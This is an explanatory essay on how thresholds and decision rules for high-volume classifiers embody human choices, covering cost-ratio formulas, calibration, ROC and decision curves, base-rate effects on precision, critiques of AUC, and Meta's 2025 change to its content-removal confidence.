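# Thresholds and decision rules as the point of human control over high-volume classifiers

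## What does a person decide when they set a threshold?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into classes, usually two, such as fraudulent and honest, spam and wanted mail, or ill and healthy. Tax offices, banks, hospitals, police forces and online platforms run classifiers over far more payments, scans, faces and messages than their staff could review. Most classifiers give each case a number, called a score, and someone has to decide what the organisation does at each score. They usually do this by setting a threshold, or cut-off, and the organisation flags or acts on any case that scores at or above it. In *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, the psychologist Swets (1992) described the threshold's function as turning evidence that comes in degrees into a yes or a no.

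Building the score and choosing the threshold are separate tasks. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a manual page for scikit-learn, a free software library for building classifiers, explains the difference with a weather example in which the chance of rain tomorrow is a statistical problem and whether to take an umbrella is a decision. A forecast of a 30% chance of rain can be correct without settling whether to take one.

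### From a claim form to a held payment

Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims in a week, 100 of which misstate the claimant's income. The office bought its classifier from the vendor that built it. The office is the deployer, the organisation that uses the classifier on real cases. One claimant submits her form, and the classifier gives it a score of 0.27 based on her stated earnings, her employer's payroll record and her past claims. The threshold is 0.2, so the office flags the claim, holds the payment and sends the file to an investigator. With a threshold of 0.5, the office would have paid her the same day.

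The woman, her form and the classifier are the same in both outcomes. EPFL, the Swiss technical university, likewise teaches its students that changing the threshold does not change the probabilities the model gives. The threshold is only one number in the decision rule, a longer instruction that turns scores and other facts into actions. The office's rule might also let a supervisor release a held payment, or exempt hospital patients' claims from the check.

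Across all 1,000 claims, three possible thresholds would give these results:

| Threshold | Misstated, flagged | Correct, flagged | Misstated, not flagged | Correct, not flagged | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92 | 162 | 8 | 738 | 92% | 18% | 36% |
| 0.2 | 80 | 90 | 20 | 810 | 80% | 10% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 45 | 18 | 55 | 882 | 45% | 2% | 71% |

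The base rate is the share of all cases that have the condition sought, here a misstated income. It is 10% whatever the threshold. At a threshold of 0.2, the office catches 80 of the 100 misstated claims, a sensitivity of 80%. The 20 it misses are false negatives. It also flags 90 of the 900 correct claims. These are false positives, and the false positive rate is therefore 10%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that have the condition, here 80 out of 170, or 47%. The false positive rate and precision are easy to mix up. An office that announces a false positive rate of 10% is accurately reporting that one correct claim in ten gets flagged, but the public still hasn't been told that more than half of the people under investigation filed correct claims.

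The meaning of the claimant's 0.27 depends on calibration, the agreement between scores and observed frequencies. If the classifier is well calibrated, about 27 in every 100 claims with her score misstate income. Some scores cannot be read as probabilities. scikit-learn offers both probability estimates and plain decision scores, with default cut-offs of 0.5 and 0 respectively. A threshold can also work on an uncalibrated score, as long as the score ranks cases sensibly, but the person who sets it cannot tell from the number how likely a claim at the threshold is to misstate income. Calibration can also worsen after deployment, and recalibration means adjusting the scores or thresholds to fit current data.

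### The operating points on offer

A classifier's operating point is its false positive rate and sensitivity at the threshold in use. On a graph with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and sensitivity on the vertical axis, the table gives three such points, (2%, 45%), (10%, 80%) and (18%, 92%). Moving the threshold from the highest score to the lowest produces a bowed line from the lower left corner to the upper right, called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) traces the plot to post-war work on radar signals, from which it spread to psychology.

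The curve shows the operating points available with this classifier, and setting a threshold means choosing one of them. The benefits office would need a better classifier to get 92% sensitivity with a 2% false positive rate. With this one, it can find more misstated claims only by wrongly flagging more correct ones, and the trade-off gets worse as the threshold falls. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 finds 35 more misstated claims and wrongly flags 72 more correct ones. Lowering it again to 0.1 finds only 12 more misstated claims and wrongly flags another 72 correct ones.

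The area under the curve, or AUC, summarises a classifier's performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random case with the condition scores higher than a random case without it, so 1 means perfect ordering and 0.5 means random ordering. Joining the office's points with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.91. The AUC is the same whether the manager picks a threshold of 0.1 or 0.5, so it is a poor guide to what claimants will experience.

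*Better Decisions through Science* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) explains the choice with a simplified test for glaucoma, an eye disease, that measures only fluid pressure. Pressures between 10 and 40 occur in both healthy and diseased eyes. A cut-off of 10 catches virtually every case but wrongly flags many healthy people. At 20, the test catches 90% of diseased eyes and wrongly flags half of the healthy ones. At 35, it flags very few healthy people but misses more than half of those with the disease.

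The best threshold depends on what the organisation means to do with a flag and how much harm each kind of error does, so a change of purpose can make a sensible threshold unsuitable. Swets and colleagues give the example of HIV antibody tests, whose thresholds were set for screening donated blood, where a false positive wastes a pint. Keeping those thresholds when the tests came into use for diagnosing people was also a decision, though apparently nobody treated it as one, and a false positive now sent a frightened, uninfected person for more testing.

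The choice of threshold can't always be separated from the choice of model. In *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2026) study misspecified prediction models, which cannot express the true probabilities. A threshold that would be optimal with a correct model may be a bad one with a misspecified model, and they treat the choice of model and threshold as a single problem. When someone sets a threshold of 0.2 believing it means a one-in-five chance, the model's errors carry over into their decision rule.

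### Kinds of decision rule

The simplest decision rule is a single cut-off. Google's introductory machine learning lesson *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* uses the example of a spam filter. If the model scores an email 0.75, the chosen threshold determines whether the filter treats the email as spam and moves it to a separate folder.

An organisation with more than two possible actions can sort cases into tiers. Between 2015 and 2020, the UK Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officers gave applications more or less scrutiny depending on the level. *When is a decision automated?* recounts that the practice was not publicly known until two civil society organisations challenged it in 2020.

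Two cut-offs can also leave a middle band for human judgment. According to Swets and colleagues, some graduate admissions committees predict applicants' first-year grades, generally admit those above a high mark, generally reject those below a low one, and read the files in between. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, work out where such a band should lie. If a case has a calibrated probability *p* of belonging to the class sought, an automatic decision for the more likely class is wrong with probability min(*p*, 1 − *p*). This probability of error is highest at *p* = 0.5 and approaches zero as *p* nears 0 or 1. To maximise correct decisions with a fixed number of reviews, an organisation should therefore give its reviewers the cases nearest 0.5. This result assumes that reviewers never err and that a wrong flag is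 as bad as a missed case.

Under top-k selection, an organisation ranks its cases by score and acts on the *k* highest, where *k* is often the number its staff can handle. Nobody chooses the cut-off directly; it is the score of the last selected case. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) defines it as the threshold that exactly satisfies the capacity constraint. A benefits office with investigators for 170 claims would have a cut-off of 0.2 this week and perhaps 0.3 the next under the same rule. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) contrasts these capacity-matching thresholds with prediction-based ones, which practitioners set without considering staffing, for example by fixing a minimum sensitivity.

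Some high-volume rules use a direct measurement instead of a score from a trained model. For example, a Dutch speed camera measures a car's speed, and a driver 15 kilometres an hour over the limit gets a fixed fine regardless of the circumstances.

### From the official to the rule

When cases are too numerous or arrive too fast for people to review, discretion moves from the official handling the case to whoever sets the rule. Discretion is the freedom to decide how a general rule applies to a particular person. This claim goes back to *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* by the public administration scholars Bovens and Zouridis (2002), which used speed cameras and student grants as case studies. They started from the political scientist Michael Lipsky's idea of the street-level bureaucrat, an official such as a welfare worker or police officer who meets citizens directly and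 in effect makes policy by deciding case after case.

The officials who awarded Dutch student grants once knew many of their students and judged each one's need. They gave a young woman less than a young man because she could sew her own clothes, and a department head who saw a student arrive by car concluded that he could pay for his own education. Computers came in during the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print letters. By the early 1980s an official did little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed, and after a new law in 1986 staff typed in forms and the computer decided. Bovens and Zouridis call this stage a screen-level bureaucracy. In the system-level bureaucracy that follows, applicants enter their own data and no official handles a routine case unless the citizen objects.

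The discretion moved to the people who defined the law's vague terms and turned them into decision trees. Bovens and Zouridis regard these system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts as the new equivalents of street-level bureaucrats. In one case, the designers built into the student finance system a reading of the travel-expense rules that an administrative court later rejected. The change also had merits, since a program, unlike an official, isn't influenced by seeing who came by car.

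Those systems ran on hand-written rules, so extending the point to thresholds needs an argument. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) come close to supplying one in *Automated Discretion*. A computer decided some 90% of the 11 million Dutch tax returns filed each year, and fraud risk rules set the rest aside for an official. The tax administration had announced that data analysis would replace those rules. Officials who still judge cases therefore judge the ones selected using parameters that somebody set, and a cut-off on a learned score is such a parameter. Zouridis and colleagues limit the claim to large agencies that make thousands of routine decisions, and they concede that in complex cases staff can still steer the result by how they enter the data.

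Later writers have mostly extended the claim rather than tested it. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, stresses that a frontline official could relax a rule for one person, whereas relaxing an encoded rule means redesigning the system. A single administrative decision switched on MiDAS, Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud, which falsely accused tens of thousands of people. Reversing that decision took nine years and a $20 million settlement. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026) cites the Canadian government's own impact assessment of its visa triage, which states that officers will not know the rules that sort the applications. This keeps the algorithm from influencing their judgment, but it also gives them no say in the sorting.

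*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) therefore places human authority over such systems in their design and governance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes between a person "in the loop", who approves each decision, one "on the loop", who watches and steps in on exceptions, and one "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall results. Whoever sets a threshold is over the loop. The same work adds that a manager who is responsible on paper but neither understands the system nor can change it does not count as having control.

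### Who holds the choice

- A vendor or software maker holds it by default. A deployer that uses scikit-learn's probabilities and changes nothing gets a cut-off of 0.5, which the library's own manual considers far from ideal for most uses.
- A data scientist holds it when tuning the threshold to maximise a measure of performance. Unless the user names another measure, scikit-learn's tool maximises balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and the share of condition-free cases that stay unflagged.
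- An operational manager holds it when business or staffing needs settle the matter. In scikit-learn's insurance example, the company's own measure of utility brings the cut-off down to around 0.02.
- A regulator or professional body can set it for a whole field. An American Society of Clinical Oncology guideline, which Dominitz and Manski cite, recommends considering preventive drugs when a woman's predicted five-year risk of invasive breast cancer is above 0.0166.
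- A legislature can write it into law, as with Dutch speeding fines. A prosecutor could once reduce a fine if a traffic sign had been missing, and the law no longer allows it.

The person with formal authority may not be the one who shapes the rule. Zouridis and colleagues note that in Dutch agencies, a minister or top manager must still decide on whatever engineers or analysts propose. Yet at the agency that collects traffic fines, a small group of developers steers much of the software's development in practice, although they have no formal authority.

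## How does a threshold weigh wrong flags against missed cases?

Each threshold the benefits office could choose trades wrong flags against missed claims at a different rate. The best one depends on how bad the office thinks each error is. If the office can put numbers on those judgments, and its scores are calibrated, it can calculate the best threshold.

### From costs to a threshold

Take a claim with a calibrated probability *p* of misstating income. If the office holds the payment, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false positive. If it pays, the expected cost is *p* × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a false negative. Holding is at least as cheap as paying when *p* × C_FN ≥ (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

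*t* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Elkan (2001) set out this derivation for machine learning in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. He notes that the costs can be money, wasted time or the severity of an illness. Under the formula, it can be best to act as if the less likely class were true, as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

If a wrong flag costs the office €100 and a missed claim €400, the threshold is 100/500, or 0.2. Costs of €1 and €4 would give the same threshold, because it depends only on their ratio. The next table shows the total cost of the office's errors under three ratios, with a wrong flag counted as one unit.

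| Threshold | Wrong flags | Missed claims | Total if a miss costs 1 | Total if a miss costs 4 | Total if a miss costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 162 | 8 | 170 | 194 | **234** |
| 0.2 | 90 | 20 | 110 | **170** | 270 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 55 | **73** | 238 | 513 |

The cheapest threshold in each column, in bold, is the one the formula gives.

The discussion so far has assumed that correct decisions have no cost. In Elkan's full version, C_FP is the extra cost of flagging a case without the condition rather than leaving it alone, and C_FN is the extra cost of missing a case with the condition rather than flagging it. C_FN is easy to overstate because it includes only the benefit that acting on the case would have brought. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that cuts the risk of a heart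 attack by a tenth and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. The threshold for treatment is a 10% risk of heart attack, where the drug prevents one attack and causes one side effect per 100 patients. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would fall to 5%, even though a heart attack would be no worse.

People also make mistakes when they fill in the costs. A much-used set of German loan records comes with a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for either correct decision. Elkan objected that a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whoever the applicant is, so the two refusal entries must be equal. The published costs include the lost profit on a refused good customer but leave out the profit on an accepted one. The threshold is 1/6 with or without this mistake, but the bank's totals are wrong.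 scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* also uses these costs. A comment in its code cites Elkan for a threshold of 1/5, but Elkan's formula gives 1/6.

### Reading a threshold backwards

The formula can be rearranged to give the cost ratio that would justify a given threshold, C_FN / C_FP = (1 − *t*) / *t*. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a ratio of 1, 0.2 to a ratio of 4, and 0.1 to a ratio of 9. An office that flags every claim scoring 0.1 or more is acting as if one missed claim were as bad as nine wrong flags, whether or not anyone there holds that view. Vickers and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a doctor who orders a biopsy, the removal of tissue for testing, when the risk of high-grade prostate cancer reaches 10%. That doctor is in effect rating a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. The breast cancer guideline's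 threshold of 0.0166 implies a ratio of about 59.

These ratios describe the cases right at the threshold. Among claims that score exactly 0.1, nine in ten are correct, so the office accepts nine wrong flags for each misstated claim it finds there. Its flags as a whole are right much more often, with 162 wrong and 92 right, because they include all the claims with high scores. A manager who looks only at the overall precision may not notice how many wrong flags the office accepts for each misstated claim it finds near the threshold.

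The same exchange rate appears on the ROC curve as a slope. If π is the base rate, the expected cost per claim is C_FP × (1 − π) × false positive rate + C_FN × π × (1 − sensitivity). All operating points with the same expected cost lie on a straight line with slope

(C_FP / C_FN) × (1 − π) / π

The best operating point is where the highest such line touches the curve. With a base rate of 10% and a miss four times as bad as a wrong flag, the line's slope is 1/4 × 9, or 2.25, so lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if it adds more than 2.25 percentage points of sensitivity for each point of false positive rate. Moving from a threshold of 0.5 to 0.2 gains the office about 4.4 points for each, but moving on to 0.1 gains only 1.5, so the line touches the curve at 0.2. Working out the relative weight given to misses and wrong flags requires the base rate as well as the curve and the chosen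 point.

### Decision curves

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, built a method for comparing classifiers on this reading. They defined a classifier's net benefit, an idea that Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, trace to utility theory, as

net benefit = (true positives / *N*) − (false positives / *N*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

where *N* is the number of cases and a true positive is a flagged case that has the condition. The last factor converts wrong flags into the currency of cases found. At a threshold of 0.2 the benefits office finds 80 misstated claims and wrongly flags 90 correct ones, each of which counts for a quarter of a find. The net benefit is 57.5 per 1,000 claims, so the classifier is worth as much as a perfect one that found 57.5 misstated claims and flagged nobody else. Holding every payment would score −125, which is worse than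 checking nothing.

A decision curve plots net benefit over the range of thresholds that a reasonable person might hold, next to the results of flagging everyone and flagging no one. Vickers and colleagues use a hypothetical study of men with a raised result on a blood test, 10% of whom have high-grade prostate cancer. A prediction model does better than giving every man a biopsy unless the doctor's threshold is below 2% or 3%. At a threshold of 10%, using the model is equivalent to sparing about 40 in every 100 men an unnecessary biopsy without missing a cancer. Vickers and colleagues stop the graph at 20% because they think it unreasonable to demand a higher risk before a biopsy. Doctors who disagree about the exact threshold can still agree that the model is worth using.

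An organisation can't use a decision curve to find out whether its threshold is wrong. The threshold determines both which cases are flagged and how much a wrong flag counts, so the method assumes that the user intends the exchange rate between wrong flags and missed cases that the threshold implies. The office's net benefit is higher at 0.1 than at 0.2 (74 against 57.5), but only because a wrong flag counts for less at 0.1.

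### What common defaults imply

The software default of 0.5 weights the two errors equally, though few organisations would say they are equally bad. In scikit-learn's German credit example, where a bad loan costs five times as much as a refused good one, the default produced a total cost of 232 on the test cases, and tuning the threshold to the costs reduced this to 134. The default can still improve on using no model. In scikit-learn's card fraud example, a model with a threshold of 0.5 earned the bank about €245,000, compared with €221,000 for accepting every payment.

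Youden's index is sensitivity minus the false positive rate, and many analysts choose the threshold that maximises it. This means finding the point where the ROC curve has a slope of 1. Setting the slope formula to 1 shows that this choice treats a miss as (1 − π) / π times as bad as a wrong flag, where π is the base rate. At a base rate of 10%, a miss counts as much as nine wrong flags. In scikit-learn's card data, where 492 of 284,807 payments are fraudulent, it would count as much as about 578. The ratio depends only on how rare the condition is, not on the harm either error does. Maximising balanced accuracy gives the same threshold and has the same problem.

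A fixed minimum sensitivity limits missed cases, but the number of wrong flags then depends on the classifier. If the benefits office had to raise its sensitivity from 80% to 92%, it would wrongly flag six correct claims for each extra misstated claim it found. To be certain of finding the last eight misstated claims, it would have to flag all 738 remaining correct ones, about 92 for each. A regulator who asks for 100% would therefore cause far more wrong flags per extra case than one who asks for 92%, though both may think they are simply being careful. A better classifier would also change the number of wrong flags at a given target, even if no one revised the rule.

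### Where the reading breaks down

A threshold's numerical value shows how wrong flags are weighed against missed cases only if the scores are calibrated. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing the prostate model's predictions by ten. The ranking and the AUC stay the same, but a man with a 40% risk is told it is 4% and does not get a biopsy. Elkan notes that naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each piece of evidence as independent, tends to rank cases correctly but pushes its probabilities too close to 0 or 1. He recommends experimenting to find the score that corresponds to the intended probability. Even when scores are miscalibrated, the share of cases just above the cut-off that turn out to have the condition gives the actual trade-off between wrong flags and missed cases. An organisation can measure that share only if it finds out which of those cases have the condition.

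A single threshold also can't express costs that vary from case to case. In Elkan's card example, refusing a payment gains the bank $20 if it is fraudulent and loses $20 if it is legitimate. Accepting a payment of *x* dollars loses *x* if it is fraudulent and earns 2% of *x* if it is legitimate. The bank should refuse when the probability of fraud is at least

(20 + 0.02*x*) / (40 + 1.02*x*)

The right threshold is about 0.40 for a $10 payment and 0.04 for a $1,000 payment. A bank that used 0.2 for everything would be right only for payments of about $65. It would refuse too many smaller payments and let through too many larger ones, and it would be odd to say the bank held any one view about the relative cost of errors.

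People also set thresholds for reasons unrelated to how harmful the errors are, such as a vendor's default, a line in a statute or the number of investigators available. *Cutoff Threshold Decisions for Classification Algorithms with Risk Aversion* shows that a risk-averse decision-maker's best threshold may also be higher or lower than that of someone who minimises expected cost, depending on the application. A threshold of 0.1 is therefore poor evidence that a manager considers a missed case nine times as bad as a wrong flag. But if the scores are calibrated, it is still good evidence of what happens to claimants, because among claims scoring 0.1, nine people with correct claims have their payments held for each misstated claim found.

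### Whose costs, and can anyone compare them?

The formula has one entry for the cost of a wrong flag, but several people may bear that cost, so the threshold depends on whose costs are counted. Suppose a missed claim costs the benefits office €450 and a wrong flag takes up €50 of an investigator's time. If the office counts only its own costs, the threshold is 0.1. If it adds €400 for the harm a held payment does to the claimant, such as late rent and borrowing, the threshold rises to 0.5. Both calculations are correct for the costs they include.

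*First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) measures benefit separately for the decision-maker and for the people it decides about, and adds a social planner who judges how the second benefit is distributed. The paper notes that a wrongly refused loan can hurt an applicant with few alternatives much more than one with savings or family help. In its analysis of the German loan data, how much benefit the lender gave up for fairness depended on the theory of justice. The lender could keep about 98% of its maximum benefit when the planner cared most about the worst-off group, but less than 75% when the planner wanted no difference between groups. Both results relied on rules that could treat groups differently, which raises legal and moral questions.

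A deeper objection is that some harms may be incommensurable, meaning that they can't be measured on a common scale. A false accusation of fraud and an overpayment from public funds could be an example. Someone who holds this view may still have to pick a threshold, but doing so doesn't mean they have priced an accusation in euros. On a more practical level, *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a study of breast irradiation, observes that in most applications the gain from a correct flag and the loss from a wrong one are unknown and impossible to measure.

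Vickers and colleagues reply that a prediction can't guide a decision without a threshold, because someone has to say whether, for example, a 40% risk of cancer is high or low. They suggest asking doctors about easy cases first, such as risks of 1% and 99%, and moving inwards until they hesitate. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* recommends asking about common medical practice, or plotting a range of exchange rates if there is no agreed one. Asking about common practice is a little circular, since that practice may rest on a cut-off that nobody thought about. Plotting a range is more useful, but the organisation still has to choose one threshold.

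### Choosing when costs or probabilities are uncertain

One way to make that final choice is to minimise the maximum regret, where regret is the gap between how a decision turns out and how the best available one would have turned out. Suppose the benefits office knows how bad a wrong flag is but can say only that a missed claim is between one and nine times as bad. Across that range, the table of totals gives a maximum regret of 97 units for a threshold of 0.1, 37 for 0.2 and 279 for 0.5. An office using this rule would pick 0.2 without having to settle on a ratio.

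The result depends on which harm the office is sure of. If it knew the harm of a missed claim but was unsure about the harm of a wrong flag, the same range of ratios would favour 0.5. Comparing regret helps when the size of the harms is uncertain, but it requires a common scale, so it can't help someone who thinks the harms can't be compared.

Dominitz and Manski apply regret mainly to the other unknown, the probabilities. They define regret as the chance that a rule makes the wrong decision multiplied by the harm when it does, and they look for the combination of model and threshold with the smallest maximum regret across all the states of the world considered possible. In their worked example, people fall into four categories. With a correct model and the optimal thresholds, maximum regret shrinks to zero as the data grow. With a misspecified model, it can be large if nothing limits what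 the true risks might be. If the planner can assume that risk never falls from one category to the next, a well-chosen threshold often brings maximum regret close to zero even with the wrong model. They therefore object to conventional cut-offs, such as one half, that are chosen without regard to the model's likely errors. Most of their analysis assumes that the welfare at stake is known, but they explain how to extend it to cases where it isn't.

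An organisation can also state openly how much weight it gives each kind of error, and leave the uncertain cases to people. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) does this for kidneys from deceased donors in the United States, nearly 30% of which never reach a patient. The organisations that place kidneys normally offer them to patients in a fixed order, and a kidney that is hard to place may deteriorate before anyone accepts it. Offering it out of order may save it, but passes over people higher on the list. The paper gives a weight of 1 to keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the queue and a weight of β to needlessly taking an easy one out. The score is the chance that someone accepts the kidney within the first 100 offers, and the kidney stays in the queue if that chance is at least 1 / (1 + β). The paper sets β at 0.5, which treats saving a kidney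 as worth twice as much as keeping to the order and gives a threshold of two thirds.

The study's system recommends an action only when the whole 99% confidence interval around the probability lies on one side of the threshold. On past data, it settled 93.5% of cases and set aside the other 6.5% for review. Readers who think queue-jumping is worse than the study assumes can enter a higher β and see what changes.

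### Meta's higher bar for removing posts

Companies rarely announce a change in how they weigh wrong flags against missed cases, but Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, did so in January 2025. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said its filters would need "much higher confidence before taking down content". He called this a trade-off, in which Meta would catch less harmful material but take down fewer innocent people's posts. These remarks don't show how large the change was.

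Meta estimated that one or two in every ten of its removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding actions against large spam attacks. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), mistakes in the United States had halved by the end of March. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75%. The company later began publishing global precision, which it estimates by having reviewers label samples of removed content. The first figures were above 90% for Facebook and 87% for Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% and 92% for the end of June 2026.

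The evidence on missed content is harder to interpret. Meta tracks prevalence, an estimate of how much of what users see breaks its rules. The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09% in the first quarter of 2025, which Meta attributed partly to its work on reducing mistakes. By the second quarter of 2026 it was 0.20–0.21%, roughly three times the level before the change. But Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes much of one rise to new training for the reviewers who label the samples, and Meta attributes the latest rise to real-world events. The prevalence of most other kinds of violation changed little.

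Removals of hateful content fell much further, from about 5.8 million items on Facebook in the last quarter of 2024 to 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to Information Age's *Meta, TikTok grilled at Antisemitism Royal Commission*. When an Australian inquiry asked a Meta executive to explain the drop, he declined to attribute it to any one cause. Meta had also loosened its rules on subjects such as immigration, and for less serious violations it had stopped scanning posts and started relying on user reports. The Anti-Defamation League, an advocacy group against antisemitism, tested the reporting system by reporting 253 accounts and posts to Instagram, which removed 19, according to Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue* (2026). That result is worrying for a system that relies on reports, but it is little evidence about the thresholds.

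Meta also switched off some error-prone systems at the same time, gave others more information and added layers of review. In March 2026 it brought in more advanced AI moderation. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports Meta's claim that the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. Employees quoted in the article say the tools struggle with nuance, especially outside English, and remove legitimate posts. If Meta's figures are right, part of the improvement came from a better classifier, which reduces both kinds of error, rather than from a new balance between them. The exchange rate Meta settled on can't be worked out from the 91% precision, because that figure is an average over all removals, including the obvious ones, while the exchange rate depends on how many of the posts just above the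 threshold break the rules.

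## Why can an accurate classifier be wrong about most of the people it flags?

Meta's 91% is a precision, which depends on the classifier, its threshold and the base rate. When the condition is rare, even a low false positive rate can produce more wrong flags than correct ones, because it applies to so many unaffected people.

### The arithmetic of a rare condition

Suppose a bank screens one million customers for money laundering, and 0.5% of them, or 5,000, are launderers. At the threshold in use, the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. It flags 4,500 launderers and misses 500. It also flags 19,900 of the 995,000 honest customers. Of the 24,400 customers it flags, only 18% are launderers.

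The bank could still call the classifier 98% accurate. Accuracy is the share of all cases classified correctly, and the classifier correctly left 975,100 honest customers alone, but by the same measure a program that flagged nobody would be 99.5% accurate.

The general formula, with π as the base rate, is

precision = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + false positive rate × (1 − π))

The top line is the share of all cases that the classifier flags correctly, and the bottom line is the share that it flags at all. Dividing right flags by wrong ones gives a version that is easier to use:

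right flags / wrong flags = (sensitivity / false positive rate) × π / (1 − π)

Doctors call the first factor the likelihood ratio. For the bank it is 90/2, or 45. Because there are 199 honest customers for every launderer, the bank gets 45 correct flags for every 199 wrong ones. Most flags are wrong whenever the likelihood ratio is smaller than the number of unaffected people per affected person.

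The same classifier at the same threshold would give very different results with other base rates:

| Base rate | Right flags per million | Wrong flags per million | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy of flagging nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90,000 | 18,000 | 83% | 97.2% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 4,500 | 19,900 | 18% | 98.0% | 99.5% |
| 0.05% | 450 | 19,990 | 2% | 98.0% | 99.95% |

Accuracy hardly changes even as precision falls sharply. A vendor's test results can be similarly misleading if launderers make up a far larger share of the test set than of the bank's customers.

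Finding more launderers wouldn't help much, because even a sensitivity of 100% would only raise the bank's precision to 20%. For half of its flags to be right, the bank would have to cut its false positive rate to about 0.45%. Raising the threshold might do that. If a higher threshold gave a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 0.2%, the bank would flag 3,000 launderers and 1,990 honest customers, but it would miss 1,500 more launderers than it does now.

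Whether 18% is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. An investigator who opens flagged files finds a launderer in about one in five, compared with one in 200 files picked at random. But if the bank closes flagged accounts automatically, 19,900 honest people lose their accounts.

Even trained people often overlook the base rate. In *Interpretation by Physicians of Clinical Laboratory Results*, Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys (1978) asked 60 doctors, students and staff at Harvard's teaching hospitals how likely a person who tests positive is to have a disease that affects one person in 1,000, if the test has a false positive rate of 5%. The answer is about 2%, assuming the test detects every case. Eleven people got it right, and the most common answer was 95%.

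### What the AUC averages over

The AUC doesn't reveal this problem any better than accuracy does. It measures only how well the scores rank cases, so it stays the same however rare the condition is. It also equals the average sensitivity across all false positive rates from 0% to 100%, weighted equally. The range from 50% to 51% therefore counts as much as the range from 0% to 1%, even though no bank would accept a false positive rate of 50%. For the bank, that would mean flagging almost half a million honest customers.

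Two models can therefore have the same AUC and perform very differently at the threshold in use. For example, model A's ROC curve might rise in a straight line to the bank's operating point, with a 2% false positive rate and 90% sensitivity, and then run straight to the top right corner. Model B's curve might rise in a straight line to a 12% false positive rate and 100% sensitivity, and then stay at the top. Both would have an AUC of 0.94.

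At a false positive rate of 2%, model A finds 4,500 launderers and model B finds about 830. To find 4,500 with model B, the bank would have to flag more than 107,000 honest customers. Model B would be the better choice if the bank had to find every case, because it can do that at a false positive rate of 12%, whereas model A would have to flag everybody. One remedy is to measure only the part of the area under the ROC curve that covers usable false positive rates, but then somebody has to decide which rates are usable.

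### Hand's objection and the replies

David Hand argued in *Measuring classifier performance* (2009) that the AUC is unsuitable even for comparing two classifiers when the costs of errors are unknown. One could then average each classifier's losses over a range of cost ratios, using the best threshold for each ratio. A fair comparison gives each ratio the same weight for both classifiers, because the harm of a missed case depends on the problem, not on the classifier. Hand proved that the AUC amounts to an average of this kind in which the weights come from the distribution of each classifier's own scores, so they can differ between classifiers.

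If the benefits office compares two calibrated classifiers by AUC, it may be weighting errors differently for each. AUC mainly treats a missed claim as 19 times as bad as a wrong flag for a classifier that scores most claims near 0.05, and as 99 times as bad for one that scores most near 0.01. Nobody at the office has chosen either figure. Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same distribution of how bad one error is relative to the other for every classifier. His original default put most weight on the two errors being roughly equally bad, an odd assumption for rare conditions. In *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2014), he and Christoforos Anagnostopoulos replaced that default with one that depends on the base rate.

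Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri pointed out in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* (2011) that Hand's result assumes people always use the best threshold for their costs. If the threshold is instead the score of a randomly drawn case, and all cost weightings are equally likely, the expected loss falls in a straight line as the AUC rises, and the weights are the same for every classifier. Their *A Unified View of Performance Metrics* (2012) linked the AUC to organisations that decide what share of cases to flag, rather than what score to require.

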